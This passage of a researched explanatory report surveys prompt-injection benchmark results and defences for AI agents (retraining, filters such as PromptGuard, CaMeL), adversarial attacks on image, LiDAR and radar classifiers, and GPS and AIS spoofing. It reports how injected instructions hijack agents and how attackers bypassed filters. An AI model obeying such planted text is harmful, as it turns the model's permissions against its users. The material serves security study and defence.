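| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,130 attacks | – | 20.0% within 15 | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 attacks | – | 27.0% within 15 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks | – | 8.5% within 15 | OpenAI |

GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on OpenAI's set than on Anthropic's, so the tests differ and the table can't show how far apart Opus 5 and Astra are. Comparing each model with its predecessor on the same test is safer, and by that measure both developers cut the success rate to roughly a third.

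The figures for repeated attempts matter more than those for a single one, because an attacker can usually send more than one document. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attack on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 38% of the time in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%, probably because some scenarios are easy to attack while others resist almost every attempt. A utility therefore can't infer much from the average about its own assistant, which might be one of the weak cases.

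Results also vary with what the agent is doing. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical screen, Anthropic's safeguards only reduced the success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. VentureBeat later reported that professional attackers hijacked Opus 4.8 in a browser about 31% of the time before safeguards engaged. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That is a large improvement, but even if the 129 were a random sample of what a browser agent encounters, the result would be compatible with about 2% of all such situations being vulnerable.

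OpenAI's internal test results look better than Gray Swan's. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%. But these tests rely on GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and OpenAI used the same approach to train the model, so the result is weaker evidence of how well it resists attackers with different methods.

The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model roughly matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test Anthropic published. In Anthropic's agent tests, however, Opus 5.5 refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model evaluated. A model can evidently become more resistant to instructions planted by outsiders without becoming more likely to refuse a malicious user.

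### What the defences cost

Developers usually harden a model by collecting attacks that work and retraining the model on them. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that a larger collection does not always give better protection. Researchers at three universities ran two attack programs against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection and then tried three new attacks on both copies. The most effective new attack hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11. Forty tasks is a small test, and the researchers had chosen known weak spots, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups. The researchers think the larger collection consisted mostly of the same few tricks in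 new words.

The paper's own method rewards the attack program for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, but attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries still exploited up to 10% of the weak spots. When not under attack, the retrained model completed 64.95% of tasks, compared with 61.86% before retraining.

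Filters can interfere more with an agent's work. PromptGuard discards any document it flags, including the parts the agent needs. Under one attack, an agent protected by PromptGuard finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks. Nasr and colleagues also bypassed PromptGuard and other filters more than 90% of the time, though they think filters are still worth having against careless attackers.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, is designed to keep the agent safe even when a model follows the injected instruction. At the water utility, one model would receive only the technician's request and write a short program to open the manual, find the greasing interval and display it. A second model, with no tools, would read the manual and return the interval. Ordinary software would run the program. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), this software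 labels each piece of data by its origin and checks every tool call against fixed rules. The sentence about the filter would reach only the model without tools, so that sentence could not add a command to the program.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks, CaMeL was much more secure than filtering the available tools or marking trusted text, with a fairly modest loss of usefulness. However, CaMeL does not ensure that the manual is accurate, so a dishonest supplier could still print the wrong greasing interval. It is also poorly suited to requests such as "follow the supplier's procedure for changing the seal", because the first model cannot plan the steps without reading the manual. In systems with several agents, there is also a risk that an instruction planted in a database will pass from one agent to another.

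David C recommends a simpler rule from an online discussion, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. After opening the manual, the assistant could do only what the supplier is allowed to do, and a person would have to approve any order. The utility would save less labour than it had hoped.

### Can the flaw be removed?

David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers can fix SQL injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that outsiders may always be able to trick into using its permissions for them. He says owners can make attacks less likely and less damaging, but a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. OpenAI similarly conceded in December 2025 that the problem might never be fully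 solved.

The falling success rates are consistent with his view, because he never claimed that attacks must succeed often. But they show that even if nobody can remove the flaw, successful attacks may become rare enough for many uses. A company whose agent sorts invoices might reasonably accept a 2% chance of failure after 15 strong attempts. A water utility shouldn't accept the same odds for an agent that opens valves, since one successful attack could cause serious harm and a hostile state can make thousands of attempts. The benchmarks also test only known attacks, and Nasr and colleagues showed how quickly a good score on those can collapse.

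For such a utility, safeguards outside the model are more dependable. A pump controller that rejects unsafe settings will do so whoever or whatever sends them. David C also advises owners to log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need practice. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, even the weakest model resisted about eleven attempts for every one that succeeded, which supports his reasoning. But an injection that the model ignores produces no failed call, so the log may miss many early attempts.

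## Images and sensor readings altered to fool a trained model

An attacker who can alter an image of a ship, or the ship itself, may be able to change the label a classifier gives it. Sometimes a change too small for a person to notice is enough. Prompt injection does not work on a ship classifier because the classifier does not take instructions.

### Why small changes add up

Suppose the strait system decides whether a ship is a naval vessel by computing a linear score w·x. Each x is the brightness of one pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and each w is a fixed weight. A score above zero means "naval vessel". The attacker may shift every pixel by at most ε. To lower the score as far as possible, he darkens each pixel that has a positive weight and brightens each pixel that has a negative one. Every pixel then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

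ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_n|)

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels (100 by 100) and the average absolute weight is 0.01. If ε is 0.01, no pixel changes by more than 1% of the brightness range, but the score moves by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0. A frigate's score would fall from 0.8 to −0.2, and the model would no longer classify it as a naval vessel.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large, a random pattern of lighter and darker pixels typically moves the score by about 0.01, a hundred times less. A model can therefore do very well on grainy pictures and still fail against an attacker.

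Deep networks are not linear, but for very small changes they behave almost as if they were. The gradient, which measures how fast the model's error L rises as each pixel brightens, takes the place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

As before, θ stands for the parameters and y for the correct label. One large step can overshoot, because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps of size α instead. It recalculates the gradient after each one and pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. Writing Π for that pull, each step is

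x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y)))

Researchers often test models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that nearly all models without special training get fewer than one in ten pictures right when tested this way. AutoAttack is designed for an attacker who can edit the pixels directly, and the attacker normally needs the model's parameters to compute the gradient. An attacker without the parameters can compute the alteration on a similar public model and hope that it also fools the real one. Researchers call this a transfer attack.

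### Printed patterns

A smuggler who wants to fool a coastguard's image-recognition model has to change the boat itself, because he can't edit the pixels in the camera. The pattern he puts on the boat has to keep fooling the model as the distance, angle and light change. Attackers usually design such a pattern by pasting a trial version into many pictures, randomly changing its size, rotation and brightness, and adjusting it until it works well on average.

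*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) adds two penalties to this search, one for colours that a printer can't reproduce and one for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. In a simulation with patterned strips laid around a car, the patterns cut the detector's confidence by 33% without the second penalty, by about 80% with a moderate one, and by 47% with a very strong one, which smoothed the pattern almost to a single colour. Training the patterns on simulated fog, rain and snow made them less effective.

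The umbrella experiment in *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) is a strong test because a moving machine had to react to a printed pattern. Many camera drones can follow a person automatically. The software draws a box around the person in each frame, and if the box shrinks, which normally means the person is moving away, the drone flies closer. The pattern on the umbrella made the software draw the box too small. The drone flew closer, and because the pattern still worked at the shorter distance, it flew closer again.

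The researchers first flew a drone they had built themselves, whose tracking model they knew. Every time, the umbrella drew it close enough for someone to catch it with a net gun, interfere with its sensors or make it crash. They then tried three commercial drones, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, without access to their software. The attack worked on these too, and some demonstrations ended in a capture or a crash. Police, border forces and stalkers all use drones with this tracking function, and the researchers point out that a stalking victim could use the umbrella in self-defence.

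### Laser pulses and mirrors

A LiDAR sensor fires laser pulses and times their reflections to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. An attacker can overwrite the true reflections by firing stronger pulses at the sensor. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside device that finds a car's LiDAR with an infrared camera and keeps a laser trained on it from up to 110 metres away. They presented their experiments in 2025 in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*.

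Researchers tested a laser device on a closed road, with a car approaching a pedestrian who stood beside the lane. The device flooded the car's sensor with rapid pulses, and most of the data points representing the pedestrian vanished. At 60 km/h, the detection software missed the pedestrian in at least 96% of cases until the car was 20 metres away, the braking distance at that speed excluding reaction time. With the laser off, the software found the pedestrian every time at 20 to 30 metres.

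The team also created a ghost wall of more than 1,000 false points. That attack works only if the attacker can predict where the sensor will point next, and many newer sensors vary their timing at random. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, sending pulses in pairs and accepting only reflections with the right gap between them. On two such sensors, the original attack removed at most about 20% of the points.

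Sato and colleagues then changed the attack so that the laser fired only while the sensor was scanning the target and cooled down in between. This allowed much faster pulses, which removed 96% to 100% of the points indoors. On the road at 60 km/h, the new attack hid the pedestrian every time at distances beyond 40 metres, but 50% of the time at 20 to 30 metres. At that range the software found the pedestrian 49% of the time even without an attack, so the laser may have made no difference.

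In the last test, a self-driving vehicle hit an inflatable car at about 5 km/h. In a separate run at up to 15 km/h, it stopped in front of the ghost wall for as long as the attack lasted. It had an older sensor with a predictable scan, and the team had no track for repeating the test at high speed. The vehicle's software grouped nearby points into obstacles by a fixed rule rather than with a learned system. The false points mislead any program that reads them, so the laser attack is better described as spoofing than as an adversarial example.

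Mirrors can have a similar effect without a laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows that a mirror can make a LiDAR detect an obstacle that isn't there or miss one that is, although it tested the consequences for driving in a simulator. *MirrorGuard* (2026) notes that the attacker needs no knowledge of the detection software, because the false position is already in the raw measurements. It also cites an experiment by Wan and colleagues in which cardboard boxes beside the road made cautious driving software stop permanently. A better detector would not have helped, because the boxes were real.

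A false reading does not always cause an accident. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on vehicles, traces the steps from a hidden object to a collision. For a collision to happen, the attack has to be almost continuous, and the vehicle's software has to prioritize the LiDAR over its other sensors.

### Radar and overhead images

Overhead images are usually taken from much farther away than those from a drone following a pedestrian, so a pattern meant to fool a detector has to work when the target is only a few pixels wide. Woo and Lee report tests with cars seen from a height of about 40 metres and from a drone at 60 metres. In simulation, strips laid around the car worked best, cutting the detector's confidence by 85.5%, compared with 72.6% for a sheet on the roof. With printed patterns on a real street, the roof sheet worked better. It cut confidence by 66% to 80%, while the strips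 cut it by 57% and 25% in the two cases tested. Woo and Lee suspect that the strips were easily misaligned, whereas the sheet moved with the car. The table of street results cites a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may be several years old.

In the simulation, the detector, an older model called YOLOv3, had an accuracy score of 56% on unaltered pictures. A roof sheet with a random pattern cut this to 20%, and the optimised pattern cut it to 6%. Most of the drop therefore came from covering the roof at all, which people could do with a tarpaulin before neural networks existed.

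Radar satellites can image the ground through cloud and at night. Their images are hard for people to interpret, so users rely more on software, and an attacker has less need to make an alteration look natural. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated an attack with corner reflectors, which are metal plates joined at right angles that send a strong echo back to the radar. Their program calculated where to put four reflectors on and around a vehicle without being given the radar's viewing angle. The classifier then mislabelled the vehicle 69.1% of the time. The program was given full details of the classifier, and Lemeire and colleagues say nobody has yet carried out such an attack against a real radar in flight.

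Car radars have had more practical attention. The 2025 survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* describes steel-foil tags, three centimetres square, that hide a target from radar. It also describes MadRadar, a system that works out an unknown radar's settings and then adds, removes or moves objects in that radar's readings.

In the best-known military case, which comes from a war, satellite pictures in 2023 showed Russian bombers at Engels air base with car tyres laid across their wings. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft, according to The Defense Post (2024). Her explanation is plausible, but The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* calls their effectiveness unknown and suggests that they may also have been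 meant to break up the aircraft's heat signature.

Armies have long used dummy tanks and mock airbases to deceive opponents. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) suggests that a state could in future insert computer-generated satellite images into an opponent's image supply instead. In peacetime, this could make troops appear to be gathering at a quiet border, but the paper treats the scenario as hypothetical.

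### Why commercial cars were harder to fool

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented in February 2025, tested whether this weakness was common, using four recent car models from leading brands. The team reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from recognition systems, and computed each attack on two public AI models. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, AI model, car and sign type. The team ran each combination three times.

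Only two of the 30 combinations worked, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to models that the attacker had not seen. Both successes were against the same car's stop sign recognition, where the stickers worked in all three runs, so the overall rate understates the risk for that car.

Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory may be one reason for the low rate. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. A sticker meant to hide a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car might recognise the sign, while a fake sign only has to fool the car once. If the chance of success at each of n independent moments is p, the sticker hides the sign with probability pⁿ, and a fake sign fools the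 car with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for repeated prompt injections.

If a car has ten chances to detect a sign and remembers any sign it detects, a sticker that works 90% of the time hides the sign on only about 35% of approaches. A fake sign that works 10% of the time is accepted on about 65% of them. Wang and colleagues found that when they accounted for this memory, the success rates of some attacks fell from the published figures of roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the model.

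But memory can't explain the whole result, because the car that the stickers fooled had it and the one car without it resisted all six attacks. The attackers' ignorance of the cars' trained models probably mattered more. Wang and colleagues knew of no general way to extract a model from a commercial car. Xie and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the sign study, later judged it feasible to buy a drone and reverse-engineer its tracking model. A state could afford to do the same for every type of camera that its neighbour's coastguard uses.

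The test conditions also helped the cars somewhat, because driving at 5 miles per hour on sunny afternoons gave their cameras many clear views of each sign. The cars would have fewer chances to recognise a sign at normal road speed.

Some of the protection in these products was accidental. LiDAR makers introduced random timing and pulse fingerprinting to stop sensors on different cars from interfering with one another, and the cars' memory of signs suits the way drivers use signs. Deliberate checks can also be inexpensive. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used false laser points to make a vehicle misjudge its own position, much as a false satellite signal might. They could detect the attack by comparing the vehicle's movement as measured by the LiDAR with measurements from its inertial sensors, which the laser doesn't affect.

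### Training a model on attacks

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training. At each step, the training program attacks the current model, then adjusts the parameters so that the model gets the attacked pictures right. In notation, it looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average over the training examples of

max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), where no pixel of δ exceeds ε

The program usually approximates the maximum with several steps of projected gradient descent, which makes training much slower. Training with only the one-step attack is faster but can fail badly. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a model trained this way that correctly labelled 84.89% of unaltered pictures but 0.00% of those altered by AutoAttack. The model had learned to resist only the attack used in its training, and many of the prompt-injection defences failed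 in the same way.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares ordinary image classifiers with the 186 models on RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers hardened by adversarial training. The newest models in the ranking date from 2024. The table shows the most robust model for CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small pictures in ten categories, and for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand categories.

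| Test | Largest change per pixel | Best ordinary model, unaltered pictures | Most robust model, unaltered pictures | Most robust model, under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (about 3%) | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 (about 1.6%) | 91.0% | 78.80% | 62.12% |

This is a great improvement on undefended models, which fail almost completely, but an attacker still defeats the better of the two on about a quarter of the pictures. The hardened models also make more mistakes when nobody is attacking, partly because the best ordinary models have better designs. When Bunzel compared models of the same or a similar design, adversarial training still lowered accuracy on unaltered images by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. For a coastguard that sees thousands of ships for every disguised one, adversarial training could mean more wrong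 labels overall.

Larger models and more training data make a model harder to fool, but only up to a point. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites a finding that accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images levels off near 90%, partly because some of the images also fool people.

### A guarantee with a radius

Adversarial training comes with no proof, so a stronger attack may always turn up. Randomized smoothing offers one. The owner makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the top answer has a probability of at least p under this noise, and p is more than one half, then no change to the picture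 smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 0.9 it is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the guaranteed radius is about 0.64.

The proof uses the worst possible model that still gives the top answer with probability p. For such a model, a straight boundary separates the noisy copies that get the top answer from the rest. Moving the picture a distance r towards that boundary lowers the probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). The top answer keeps its majority as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

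More noise widens the radius for a given p, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise, so p tends to fall. The owner can only estimate p by running the model on many noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. These repeated runs are slow, and *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls this the method's main weakness. The delay could rule the method out for a drone that must react within a fraction of a second. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues could guarantee correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of ImageNet pictures.

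The radius is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and 0.64 is a small one. In the 10,000-pixel picture of the frigate, changing every pixel by 0.01 is barely visible, but it gives a distance of √10,000 × 0.01 = 1.0, which is outside the radius. A painted patch of 20 by 20 pixels that changes each pixel by 0.5 gives a distance of 10, about sixteen times the radius.

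Smoothing does not guarantee that a model will recognise a decoy. Suppose a neighbouring state anchors an inflatable frigate in the strait, and a camera takes a picture of it that nobody alters. Smoothing guarantees that very similar pictures will get the same label, but not that the label is right. If the model confidently mistakes the decoy for a warship, it will make the same mistake with those pictures.

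A second kind of sensor is more useful here, because a balloon that looks right to a camera may return the wrong radar echo, but the neighbour can respond by fitting reflectors to the balloon. The survey of radar attacks already lists objects made of metal foil and stickers that disrupt systems combining several sensors.

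## False signals for navigation, ship and aircraft tracking, and power grids

A coastguard that doubts a camera image can compare it with the position the ship broadcasts by radio, but that position can also be false. Ships normally get their position from satellite navigation, and an attacker with a transmitter can make a ship's receiver calculate the wrong position. An attacker can also broadcast positions for a ship that isn't there.

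### How a false signal moves a receiver

Each satellite of the Global Positioning System (GPS) carries atomic clocks and broadcasts the time and its own orbit. A receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive and multiplies the delay by the speed of light, c, to get a distance. The receiver's own cheap clock is slightly wrong, by the same unknown amount b for every satellite. If p is the receiver's position, s_i the position of satellite i and t_i the measured delay, then

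c·t_i = |p − s_i| + c·b

The unknowns are the three coordinates of p and the clock error b, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

The same calculation is easier to follow in one dimension. Suppose a ship is in a straight channel 300 km long with a transmitter at each end. The ship has two unknowns, its distance x from the western end and its clock error, so two signals are enough. Radio waves cover 300 km in a millisecond. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the clock error and leaves

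x = 150 + 150(t₁ − t₂)

with x in kilometres and the delays in milliseconds. A counterfeit western signal that arrives 0.02 milliseconds late moves the computed position 3 km to the east. If the attacker delays both signals by 0.02 milliseconds, the position stays right but the ship's clock is wrong by that amount. Telephone networks and power grids take their time from GPS, so an attack on the clock can matter to them even though they never move.

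The true signals are weak and easy to drown out. Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, compares their strength to that of a couple of light bulbs seen from over 20,000 km away. Civilian GPS signals are also unencrypted. A Stanford researcher told the journalist Katherine Dunn that a laptop and $50 of equipment are enough to counterfeit them, according to the Institute of Current World Affairs' review of her book *Little Blue Dot*. Obozrevatel's *Цифрова пастка*, which relays a report in The Telegraph, describes the usual method, in which one transmitter jams the true signals and another then broadcasts false ones.

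An attacker can move the false position slowly. Srivastava, Srivastava and Vemuri (2026) cite earlier demonstrations in which attackers led ships off course without setting off an alarm. Such a drift often looks like the effect of wind or current.

### Reports without proof of origin

Ships above 300 gross tons and all passenger ships must carry the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio that broadcasts the ship's identity number, position, speed and course. Aircraft have a similar system called ADS-B. Neither system attaches a digital signature to its messages, so a receiver has no proof of who sent them.

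When someone spoofs a ship's GPS, its AIS radio works normally but broadcasts the wrong position. A crew can also falsify its own reports, which *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) calls self-spoofing. Its example is the Hyperion, a tanker under sanctions for carrying Russian oil, which appeared to be inland near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route reported normal positions. Insurers and ports treat AIS silence as a warning sign, which gives sanctioned ships a reason to falsify their positions rather than simply switch AIS off. The Georgia Institute of Technology researchers found between 16 and 215 sanctioned ships that had probably done the same as the Hyperion, depending on how strict the test was.

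Spoofers can also fake a ship's entire voyage. In February 2021, AIS showed nine Swedish naval vessels on manoeuvres near Karlskrona, but the Swedish navy confirmed that the positions were false. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes how an analyst found a pattern in these messages that genuine ones lacked, then searched a worldwide archive for it. The search found nearly 100 naval vessels, mostly American and European, with suspicious tracks between August 2020 and July 2021.

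The analyst compared 15 of them, from seven countries, with satellite pictures taken at the same time. In every case the sea was empty where the suspicious track put the ship. When the same ships sent normal messages, the pictures showed them where the messages said they were. One false track placed the British aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth and five other warships about 20 miles off Ireland. Another showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate leaving Odessa for the Russian naval base at Sevastopol in June 2021, while a live webcam showed both ships still in Odessa. Some tracks showed NATO ships entering Russian waters, which could serve as a pretext for a hostile response.

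Nobody has established who made these tracks or how they entered the data. Receivers on land picked them up but satellites did not, and one receiver in Poland reported a ship more than 300 miles away, far beyond the receiver's normal range. This suggests that someone may have fed at least some of the messages into the data network without transmitting them by radio. In that case, a nearby ship would have seen nothing unusual, and the tracks would have deceived only people following the data remotely.

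### What a learned tracker does with false positions

A machine-learning tracker predicts where each ship will go next and matches radar echoes to ships' AIS radio reports. If radar puts a tanker in one place and AIS puts it 5 km away, the tracker may average the two positions, show two ships or discard one source. An anomaly detector learns normal traffic patterns from past tracks and raises an alarm when a new track differs too much from its prediction.

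Such a detector should easily notice a tanker that jumps onto an airport runway. It is much less likely to notice the invented warships, because whoever made them put them mostly in places where warships normally use AIS, moving at believable speeds. Only the details of the messages revealed that they were fake, so a detector trained on movements alone would probably have missed them.

Harmless errors are also often mistaken for spoofing, because ordinary AIS data contain many of them. Park, Cho and Son (2026), in *Wide-Area GNSS Spoofing and Jamming Detection Using AIS-Derived Spatiotemporal Integrity Monitoring*, list duplicated identity numbers, wrong timestamps and retransmitted old messages. If two ships share a number, a tracker that treats them as one ship will show it jumping between their positions. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) reduces such false alarms by keeping only events in which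 several ships jump from one shared area to another, but some harmless errors still get through.

False positions have already reached the companies that sell shipping data. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that on 10 March 2026, during the war with Iran, ships off the United Arab Emirates falsely appeared to sail in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. The analytics firm Kpler added monitoring to filter out the errors. Newsinfo.ru's *Суда внезапно оказались под подозрением* cites the head of the company Privateer on another case, in which spoofing moved a tanker's reported position from the port of Fujairah to an Iranian island. The tanker's bank transactions were frozen for 45 days during a check for sanctions violations. Neither account says whether a machine-learning system had processed the data.

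### How common spoofing is at sea

On 29 September 2026, Raymaker and colleagues published the first worldwide measurement of large-scale GPS spoofing at sea, according to RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026). They used AIS reports sent by more than 367,000 ships between late November 2024 and early February 2025. Their program predicts each ship's next position by assuming it keeps its speed and course. A report fails the test if it is more than 5 km from the prediction, implies a speed above 60 knots or puts the ship on land. If at least 70% of the reports a ship sends in half an hour fail, the program records a spoofing episode.

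The program then looks for places where several ships had episodes at the same time, because a spoofer affects every receiver within range while a broken radio affects one ship. Raymaker and colleagues found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, about 0.7% of the ships they studied. The median episode lasted 40 minutes. The episodes clustered in 31 areas, and the evidence for spoofing was strong in 22 of them. Thirteen of those 22 matched outside reports, and nine appeared to be new.

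The nine areas may not all be new, since five are in the North Sea and the Baltic, and *SeaSpoofFinder* had already reported spoofing in the Baltic in February 2026. But independent reports also make it more likely that spoofing occurred there. The number of ships affected is much less certain than the locations. In the Gulf of Mexico, it was 13 under the strict test and 1,196 if a single failed report was enough to count a ship. The program also misses slow drifts, short attacks and attacks on one ship, so the researchers regard their results as a lower bound.

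The most expensive case came in May 2025, when the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea. Salvage took more than five weeks. According to Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea*, the ship seemed to its navigators to have jumped hundreds of miles south and set off in a new direction, which disoriented them. The tracking companies Windward and Pole Star Global considered GPS interference likely, according to IMarEST (2025). Raymaker and colleagues found that other ships had appeared on the same false line near Port Sudan in January. Its latitude matched the Antonia's to the fifth decimal place, or about a metre, so the same source was probably still operating in May. This makes spoofing a convincing explanation for the false track, but it doesn't show how much the crew's response contributed to the grounding.

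### How many flights

Counts of affected flights vary with the method and with whether they include jamming. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* cites a working group's estimate of about 41,000 spoofed flights in one month of 2024. El Mostrador's *La invisible guerra aérea por el control de los GPS* (2026), a BBC report in Spanish, uses figures from SkAI Data Services, an aviation consultancy.

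| Period | Area | Spoofed flights | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2023 | Worldwide | 27 | Obozrevatel |
| 15 July to 15 August 2024 | Worldwide | About 41,000 | EconoTimes |
| 1 August 2024 | Worldwide | 1,394 | Obozrevatel |
| 1 August 2025 | Worldwide | 806 | Obozrevatel |
| January 2026 | The Gulf | 14 | El Mostrador |
| February 2026 | The Gulf | 99 | El Mostrador |
| March 2026 | The Gulf | 5,381 | El Mostrador |
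| 1 August 2026 | Worldwide | 1,444 | Obozrevatel |

UNIDIR's often-quoted estimate of a 500% rise covers only January to August 2024. The August figures suggest that spoofing has stayed common since then but has not grown steadily, although four single days are weak evidence for a trend. Regional numbers follow the fighting much more closely. In the Gulf, they jumped after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the Baltic region, SkAI's count rose from 17,243 in 2024 to 59,447 in 2025, as Russia and Ukraine used more drones.

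### Deception or spillover

Most of these aircraft and ships were probably not the intended targets. Armed forces spoof GPS to send drones and missiles off course, and the false signal affects every civilian receiver in range. In late May 2026, a Royal Air Force plane carrying the British defence secretary over Estonia began broadcasting a false position near St Petersburg, 300 km away, and a speed of 11 km/h. More than 100 passenger aircraft also broadcast wrong positions that day, which suggests interference across the whole area rather than an attack on the minister.

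The false position can be a clue to the purpose of the spoofing. Near Gaza, dozens of ships appeared to be at an airport in Jordan, a position no captain would believe. Raymaker and colleagues think air defences were probably the cause, partly because the episodes coincided with heavy fighting. Goward's *Russian GPS spoofing threatens safety of navigation* describes an earlier study by the research group C4ADS that found almost 10,000 cases of spoofing affecting more than 1,300 ships over two years. Many cases coincided with President Putin's movements, so the ships may have been caught up in efforts to protect him from drones.

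The invented warships and the Hyperion's false positions were deliberate deception. The Antonia is harder to classify because, although someone sent the false signals on purpose, AIS data can't show where the transmitter was or whether ships were the target. An incident in November 2026 is also unresolved. *Ρωσικό πολεμικό πλοίο ύποπτο για παρεμβολές σε 140 πτήσεις των British Airways* (Πανούσης, 2026) reports that about 140 aircraft briefly lost GPS near the British coast and that a Russian warship was suspected. Losing the signal suggests jamming rather than spoofing.

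None of these accounts shows a machine-learning system being fooled. The false positions misled navigators, pilots and people who read tracking data. Even the detection programs mostly used conventional methods. Raymaker and colleagues used a standard motion filter and a clustering rule, and Global Fishing Watch searched for a known pattern.

For now, spoofing may affect AI mainly by encouraging its use. Federico Mantellassi, a UNIDIR researcher quoted in Gaur's *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns*, says that armed forces justify AI in drones partly by the need to operate when an enemy has cut the radio link. A drone that steers by camera avoids false GPS signals, but a printed pattern may fool it.

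### Why pilots think a crash unlikely

Airliners have other ways to navigate besides GPS. An inertial navigation system tracks the plane's movement with onboard accelerometers and gyroscopes, which need no outside signal. Pilots can also use radar and radio beacons on the ground. Brian Smith, an expert quoted in The Telegraph's report, calls it fantastical that spoofing could lead a pilot from cruising height into the sea. Another expert, Raphael Monstein, thinks an attacker would have a better chance in mountains, where a plane in level flight could hit a slope.

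Ron Hay, the president of the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations, likewise told Hunt that spoofing is an operational headache and that passengers needn't worry about their safety. But spoofed positions often falsely trigger the warning to pull up because the ground is close, and some crews switch it off. Hay fears that pilots will get used to ignoring it. This seems a more serious risk than losing GPS, because pilots have other navigation systems to replace GPS, but those systems won't restore their trust in an alarm that is usually wrong.

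Interference did contribute to one disaster. On 25 December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines flight lost GPS near Grozny and failed twice to land in fog. It turned back, lost its main controls and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board. President Putin later said that Russian air-defence missiles had exploded near the plane. Benoit Figuet, who founded SkAI, says the interference prevented the crew from landing as planned, but he doesn't regard it as the primary cause of the crash.

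### Signed signals and independent checks

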